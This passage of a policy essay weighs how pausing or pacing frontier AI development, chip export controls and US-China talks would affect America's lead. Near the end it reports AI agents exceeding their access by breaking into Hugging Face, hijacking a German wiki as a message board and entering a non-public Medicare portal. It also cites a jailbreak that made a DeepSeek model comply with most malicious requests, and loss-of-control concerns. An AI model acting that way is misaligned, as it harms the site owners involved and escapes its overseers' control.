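Suppose China is eight months behind and keeps up its present speed as long as it has American work to copy. If the United States pauses for a year, China catches up after eight months, with four months of the pause left. It ends the pause four months ahead if it can keep up that speed with nothing to copy, or two months ahead if it can manage only half that speed. Nobody has measured how much China would slow down, so Gan's model of a leader and a follower has to use an assumed value.

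### What safety rules cost, and what a pause would cost

Scott Alexander estimated the cost of ordinary safety rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which he wrote in 2025. He had in mind laws like those in California and New York, which mostly make the largest AI companies publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find. His calculation goes roughly like this:

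1. Two non-profits that already test AI models spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company might need $25 million to do the same work.
2. Training a model like GPT-6 would probably cost at least $25 billion, so the tests add about a thousandth.
3. People at AI labs told him that paperwork, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, so he multiplied by ten, to 1 per cent.
4. The next round of rules, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips, might add another 1 per cent.
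5. The United States had about ten times China's computing power. If the same money buys 2 per cent less training, its largest model can be about 9.8 times the size of China's instead of ten.

Alexander also says that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth about one to two years. If every tenfold step is worth the same amount of time, the cost of a policy in months is

time lost = (12 to 24 months) × log₁₀(old advantage / new advantage)

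and the safety rules cost between three and six days. The table compares this with some larger changes.

| Change | Advantage in computing power | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that add 2 per cent to training costs | From 10 to 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| Rules that double training costs | From 10 to 5 | 4 to 7 months |
| Large sales of advanced chips to China | From 10 to 2 | 8 to 17 months |
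| A one-year pause in making models more capable | Still 10, but unused for that purpose | Up to 12 months |

The row on chip sales uses a projection Alexander cites from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. He points out that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules say the rules would help China win, but also supported selling China chips. By his figures, the chip sales would help China more than the safety rules would.

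Alexander's estimate could be off by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion much. Rules that added 20 per cent to training costs would use up about one to two months of the US lead. He also thinks the rules might help the United States stay ahead, because they push companies to protect their models from theft and because tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle.

But none of this applies to a long pause. The rules Alexander priced make each model slightly more expensive but let companies keep building as fast as they can, whereas a pause shortens the lead by a month for every month it lasts. A one-year pause would delay development at least sixty times as long as the rules would, and it is longer than nearly every recent estimate of the lead. Alexander treats pausing separately and says most people who discuss it want both countries to stop.

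The measures that companies and researchers are now discussing fall in between. The AI Futures Project estimates that if Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days began in January 2027 and applied to every model improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are middle values, and Lifland says they are very uncertain. If China didn't slow down at all, the delay in automating office work could use up more than half of a seven-month lead, which is far more than 1 or 2 per cent but wouldn't by itself put China in front.

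Parrack argues that the United States can go slower, while companies continue to sell and use AI, because its advantage in chips will outlast its months-long lead. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast once the two are equally capable. At that point, the American lab could match the Chinese lab's pace with about 29 per cent of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security, or for running AI for customers.

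He also thinks a steadier pace might not slow development much overall. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has had to tell more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A lead is also worth little if a spy can steal it overnight, so time spent on security may save more of the lead than it loses.

This is a persuasive case for slowing down somewhat, but not for stopping, because a chip advantage produces no progress if the chips aren't used for research. The case also depends on keeping the chips out of China. If America's ninefold advantage shrank to twofold, the same square-root rule would make it only 1.4 times as fast as China, even if each country put all its chips into one project. That would leave America very little room to slow down.

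### Keeping the lead, pausing first or not slowing at all

In its May paper, Anthropic says the United States should widen its AI lead over China. It thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against distillation, might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It expects a wider lead to make everyone safer, since companies with close rivals are likely to release models sooner and test them less. It also thinks China would be more willing to negotiate about safety with a country that was far ahead.

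The paper came out four months before Amodei called for a slowdown, and the two positions are more compatible than they look. With an 18-month lead, the democracies could take the extra year or so that Amodei wants and still be ahead, which they couldn't do today.

American labs would have to build up their lead over China and use it to slow down at nearly the same time. Suppose the lead is eight months now and has to reach 12 by the end of 2028, about 25 months away. It has to grow by four months in that time, so China can progress at no more than 84 per cent of the American speed. For a lead of 24 months, the limit would be 36 per cent. If China moved at 84 per cent of America's present speed but America slowed to 80 per cent, the lead would shrink. Chip controls would therefore have to slow Chinese labs considerably more than pacing slowed American ones.

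Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think even two years would be far too short. They expect safety work to take many years, longer than any plausible American lead could cover, so they think China has to take part. They would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed because the Chinese government was determined to race regardless, they would have the United States resume research, going as slowly as it could without losing and doing what it could to slow China down.

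The fallback makes this much less risky than an open-ended pause. If the lead is eight months and talks collapse after three, the United States is still about five months ahead. But somebody has to decide when the talks have failed, and a Chinese government that wanted to catch up would have a strong reason to keep them going. A fixed-length pause, with a public date for deciding whether to continue, would limit that danger. It might also be too short, since even friendly governments rarely agree on an arms treaty within a few months.

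The proposal also depends on what China's leaders want. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and aren't aiming for AI that can match people at everything (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). Alexander had described a similar strategy, in which China accepts being a year or two behind on models and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and drones sooner.

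If China doesn't believe superintelligence is coming and isn't racing to build it, an American pause would be less dangerous than it seems. It would also be less likely to sway Beijing, which would have little reason to give anything up to prevent something it doesn't expect. And a pause in building new models wouldn't stop American factories from adopting existing ones, and adoption is where China hopes to win.

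In September the Trump administration held that America can't pause because China won't. Wang also worries more about hesitation than haste, and thinks Americans must settle their fears about AI if they want to pull ahead. The argument is strongest against a long pause by America alone, for the reasons in the table. It gives very little reason to oppose a two-month delay, or rules that slow work by a few days. Anyone who objects to those on the same grounds would have to believe the race is close enough for days to decide it. If it were, selling chips to China or leaving American labs open to theft would be extremely hard to defend.

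By November the administration had tightened the chip rules, making its position more consistent than the one Alexander criticised in 2025. It now restricts its rival but declines to limit how fast its own companies move. Anthropic wanted the first of these in May and both by the autumn.

### Beijing's answer

Beijing argues that pacing combined with chip controls is containment. Under the American proposals, everyone at the frontier would slow down while China also lost access to the best chips, so China would be agreeing to stay in second place. Anthropic says fairly openly in its paper that a large lead would let the United States get better terms.

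Americans who want both pacing and chip controls think the United States can slow down safely only with the controls in place. But the same controls give China a reason to distrust the offer. A country that wanted only safety and one that wanted supremacy would both ask for pacing and keep the chip controls, so China can't learn much about American intentions from the request. It would learn more from an American slowdown that started before China had agreed to anything, which is part of the AI Futures Project's case for pausing first.

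The two governments have begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

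US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America points out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included such an agreement.

These accounts describe no limits on how fast either country develops AI, and the United States was tightening its chip rules in the same month. Still, they make it harder to claim that China won't discuss the subject. An incident channel is also useful even if the two countries don't trust each other much, because each would want to know quickly whether an attack on its networks was deliberate or came from a runaway AI system.

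### Whether China is the more reckless party

All of this matters less if China would handle powerful AI about as carefully as the United States does. Anthropic's paper argues that it would not, and cites figures in support. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results, and none had published results on whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When CAISI used a common method of getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

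Chinese labs also often let anyone download their models. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, and the company can't take the copy back. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and it completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten tries. Those tests don't show which country's safeguards work better, because the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to see what the models could do. The public versions of the American models come with the safeguards on.

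The evidence on the other side is mostly about accidents. Parrack notes that besides breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. He mentions no comparable Chinese case, but that may be because Chinese models are weaker or because Chinese companies and officials are less likely to disclose one, so this doesn't show that Chinese labs control their systems better. Still, American companies are plainly not careful enough to make an American victory safe.

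American labs are also moving fastest towards AI that can build its own successors, which Amodei thinks would be dangerous without human involvement. If Chan is right about Chinese aims, the United States is the less cautious country in this respect. Anthropic acknowledges that more Chinese researchers now worry about safety and that some Chinese labs seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, though it says the labs' practices haven't caught up with the researchers' concerns. Alexander thinks that if America took safety seriously, it would strengthen the people in China who want to do the same.

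So China looks more careless about misuse, but there is no good evidence that it is more careless about losing control. An American slowdown would affect these two risks differently. A terrorist can already use a downloaded Chinese model, and the best downloadable model would keep improving if American labs paused, though perhaps more slowly. The danger of a superintelligence escaping control depends more on who builds it first and how rushed they are, and today the first to build it would probably be an American company.

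Anthropic also objects because it fears that the Chinese government would use AI to watch and repress people on a scale that human police never could. Better Chinese safety testing wouldn't address this, since a perfectly safe and obedient system would serve that purpose best. But this objection assumes that the government could control the AI it built. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence has much less reason to care which country builds it first.
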